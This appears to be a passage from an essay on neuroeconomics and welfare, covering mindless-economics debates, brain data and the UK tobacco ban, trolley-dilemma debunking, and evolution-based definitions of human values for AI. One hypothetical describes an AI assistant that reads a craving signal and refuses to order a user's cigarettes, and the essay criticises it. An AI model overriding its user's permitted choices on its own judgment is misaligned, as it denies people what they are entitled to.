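Some economists think the brain is irrelevant to their subject. Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer defended this position in "The Case for Mindless Economics", and Gul gives two arguments for it in *The Idea of Neuroeconomics*, a talk written with Pesendorfer. The first is that standard economic models assume nothing about the brain, so no discovery about the brain can refute them. For example, a neuroscientist may trace people's dislike of risk to fear and the amygdala. To an economist, the same dislike means that a person's utility rises more and more slowly as she gets richer, and that can be true whatever happens in her amygdala. The second is that economists define welfare in terms of choice. A definition can be replaced but not disproved, and Gul and Pesendorfer think neuroeconomics offers no replacement.

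Camerer, in *The case for mindful economics*, replies that the first argument rests only on a definition of economics that excludes the brain. He thinks brain data can help economists predict choices, which they already want to do. In one experiment, his group used choices and scans to relate people's dislike of unknown odds to activity in the OFC. From this they predicted that patients with damage there would score 0.85 on the study's scale, and the patients' choices later gave a score of 0.82. The match is impressive, but it is a single prediction about a laboratory gamble. Schipper (2009), in *How mindless is standard economics really?*, adds that standard economics already relies on evidence other than choices, because parts of its theories have content that no choice could reveal.

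Bernheim takes a middle position. He agrees with Gul and Pesendorfer that an economist who wants to know how a tax affects spending can usually study taxes and spending directly. But when a policy is new, there may be no such data, and two models that fit past choices equally well can make different predictions. Evidence about the brain might then help economists choose between them. He compares this to using a computer's code to predict what it will do in a new situation. Knowing the whole program would make prediction easy, but neuroscientists know only a few of the brain's subroutines, and a new situation may use others. He puts the burden on neuroeconomists to produce a model that predicts better, which seems fair.

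Neuroscientists can also overreach when they define concepts. Padoa-Schioppa and Assad concluded from their recordings that economic choice is essentially a choice between goods, not actions. Petracca (2022), in *The utility of goods or actions?*, objects that this turns a finding about some monkeys' neurons into a rule about what economists may study. Real choices often mix the two, as when a diner picks up a bottle and reads the label before deciding, and such choices are still economic whatever neuroscientists find in the OFC.

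For anyone designing an AI, the argument about welfare matters more. In 2004 Bernheim and Antonio Rangel argued that some drug use is a mistake. In their model, a cue can put an addicted person into a "hot" state in which she takes the drug regardless of her preferences. They supported this with research suggesting that drugs disrupt how the brain forecasts pleasure. If they are right, choices made in a hot state are poor evidence of her preferences, and we should give more weight to choices, such as throwing away her lighter, that she makes in a "cold" state.

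Gul and Pesendorfer can describe the same conflict without mentioning the brain. They treat the smoker as choosing between sets of options. She prefers an evening when she can only go for a walk to one when she can also smoke, because the cigarettes would tempt her. If she pays to have the cigarettes removed, her behaviour reveals this preference. Brain data are therefore not the only way to discover that someone is in conflict with herself.

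However, both approaches involve a moral judgement. Bernheim and Rangel must justify favouring cold-state preferences, and defining welfare as whatever people choose is no more neutral. An economist may adopt that definition for convenience, but an engineer who builds it into an AI has decided that the AI should treat every relapse as good for the smoker.

### Four conditions for using brain data

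Zhu sets out when brain data may legitimately affect a judgement about someone's welfare. There are four conditions:

1. The signal must reliably measure the quantity that researchers say it measures.
2. The data must be able to distinguish the proposed model of choice from its rivals.
3. Researchers must state what they mean by welfare, and defend it.
4. Any use of the result must be fair, practical and legitimate.

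Zhu applies these conditions to the United Kingdom's Tobacco and Vapes Act 2026, which bans tobacco sales to anyone born on or after 1 January 2009. The government justified the ban without any brain measurements, and its assessment cited only one neuroscience review. Zhu considers the measurement condition only weakly met and the condition about rival models unmet, because existing studies mostly measure responses to cues such as pictures of cigarettes, not decisions to buy.

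A simplified version of Zhu's model shows why the definition of welfare needs a separate defence:

U = λu(long-run) + (1 − λ)u(short-run)

Here λ is the weight of a person's long-run interests at the moment of choice, and U is the utility she acts on. Suppose a cigarette is worth −4 to the smoker in the long run and 6 in the short run, and not smoking is worth 0. If λ is 0.7, smoking is worth −1, so she refrains. If the sight of a packet lowers λ to 0.5, smoking is worth 1, so she smokes. A good enough brain measure might detect the fall in λ, but it would not show that the −4 is her true interest and the 6 a temptation. Most people would make that judgment about cigarettes, but they might favor the short-run interests of a miser who could never bring herself to enjoy a holiday.

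The government chose health as its standard for judging the ban. Its assessment values each year of life in good health at £70,000 and projects that the ban will prevent 154,800 deaths and 472,950 cases of four smoking-related diseases in England by 2100. Someone who cared more about adults' freedom to choose could accept these projections and still oppose the ban.

The law also raises questions of legitimacy. It classifies people by date of birth, so two adults born a few days apart will have different rights, but nobody has to have a brain scan. A law that classified people by how their brains responded to cigarettes might target addiction more precisely but also be far more intrusive. Even a policy with a good case behind it may not last. New Zealand passed a similar ban in 2022 and repealed it in 2024, before it took effect.

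The conditions would be just as useful for an AI assistant. One might read a woman's headband and refuse to order her cigarettes whenever it detects a craving. Its makers would have to show that the headband detects craving and not boredom, that craving explains her orders better than a settled wish to smoke, and why her calmer wishes should prevail. Even then, the assistant would have no right to overrule her unless someone had given it that right. Most of these objections would be much weaker if she had set the rule herself on a calm morning and could cancel it with a day's notice.

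Brain data will often be unnecessary. Zhu notes that a scan would not change the policy if behaviour already shows how large a person's bias is, as it can when economists calculate the best tax on a harmful product. The smoker could also tell the assistant that she wants to quit.

### Debunking moral intuitions

Brain research might also help by exposing moral judgements that people should not trust. The best-known attempt concerns the trolley dilemmas, of which the boxcar scenarios described earlier are a version. Most people would divert the trolley toward one person to save five, but would not push a man off a bridge to stop it. The psychologist Joshua Greene argued from brain scans that a quick emotional reaction stops people from pushing, while slower reasoning leads them to count lives. The philosopher Peter Singer added an evolutionary explanation in 2005. For most of human history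 people could hurt each other only at close range, so they evolved a strong aversion to doing that, and none to pulling a lever. Put together, the argument is roughly this:

1. People object to pushing the man because of an emotional reaction to harming someone up close.
2. Whether a harm happens up close or at a distance makes no moral difference.
3. Therefore, their objection is not good evidence that pushing him is wrong.

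Greene and Singer concluded more broadly that we should rely less on intuitions about rights and duties and more on the consequences of our actions.

In 2009 the philosopher Selim Berker objected that the neuroscience contributes almost nothing to the argument. The second premise is a moral claim, and no brain scan supports it. Anyone who accepts it needs to know only that people's judgements respond to closeness, and can learn this by asking them about different cases. It doesn't matter whether the response comes from an emotional region of the brain. Berker also doubted that closeness is the right description of the difference. Pushing the man uses his body to stop the trolley, while the person on the other track is merely in the way, and many philosophers think this matters a great deal. The evolutionary argument has a further problem, because concern for other people's welfare probably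 evolved too. If an evolved origin discredits the objection to pushing, it should also discredit the wish to save five lives.

Greene and his colleagues had by then tested the effect of physical force. About 31% of people approved of pushing the man by hand, but about 59% approved of dropping him through a trapdoor by pressing a nearby switch. His body stops the vehicle in both versions, so the use of his body can't explain the difference. The result supports the first premise, although 41% still objected to the switch. The experiment also supports Berker, because it used questionnaires and no brain scans.

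In a 2014 reply, Greene accepts that the argument needs a moral premise, but says the premise may be one that nearly everyone already holds, while the scientific finding is a surprise. For example, if a study showed that jurors were harsher on black defendants, nobody would dismiss it just because criticizing the jurors also requires the moral premise that race should not affect verdicts. He also argues, without relying on closeness, that quick emotional reactions come from genes, culture and personal experience, so they should work well on familiar problems. It would take a miracle for them to work well on problems that none of these had prepared us for, so he thinks we should reason more slowly about those.

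The comparison with jurors is a good answer to the claim that science is useless in ethics, but it doesn't refute Berker's main point. Nearly everyone agrees that race should not affect verdicts, but people disagree about whether it matters how one kills a man. Greene's advice about unfamiliar problems is sensible, though slow reasoning also starts from intuitions, such as the view that five deaths are worse than one. An AI company that discarded its raters' objections to pushing for being emotional would therefore be taking a side in a moral dispute.

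### Defining human values by evolution

Some AI safety writers draw nearly the opposite lesson from evolution. They propose defining "human values" as the moral intuitions that most people share because of their common evolved psychology. An AI could then learn these values from evolutionary science, and its designers could avoid arguing about philosophy. The definition would not cover disagreements between people unless they followed an evolved pattern. For example, if people who grew up in dangerous times always cared more about social cohesion, the definition would include that pattern.

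Singer treats an intuition's evolved origin as a reason to distrust it, while this proposal treats that origin as a point in the intuition's favor. Both arguments could rest on the same evolutionary facts, so those facts can't determine which is right.

Critics object that humans evolved to favour their own tribe, and that concern for everyone is recent and unusual. A defender replies that people should now regard the whole species as their tribe, because eight billion people share a world with nuclear weapons and extinction is permanent. That is a good reason to care about everyone, but it depends on judging that a larger tribe would be better, not only on what people evolved to feel.

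Another problem is that the definition may not give an answer when people disagree. Suppose an AI is helping a town plan its flood defences. If two plans cost the same and one saves more lives, nearly everyone will prefer that one, and the definition gives an answer. If a third plan saves still more lives by forcing 50 families out of their homes, people will disagree, and the definition may give none. The town still has to choose a plan, and its residents will have to argue about what they owe those families.
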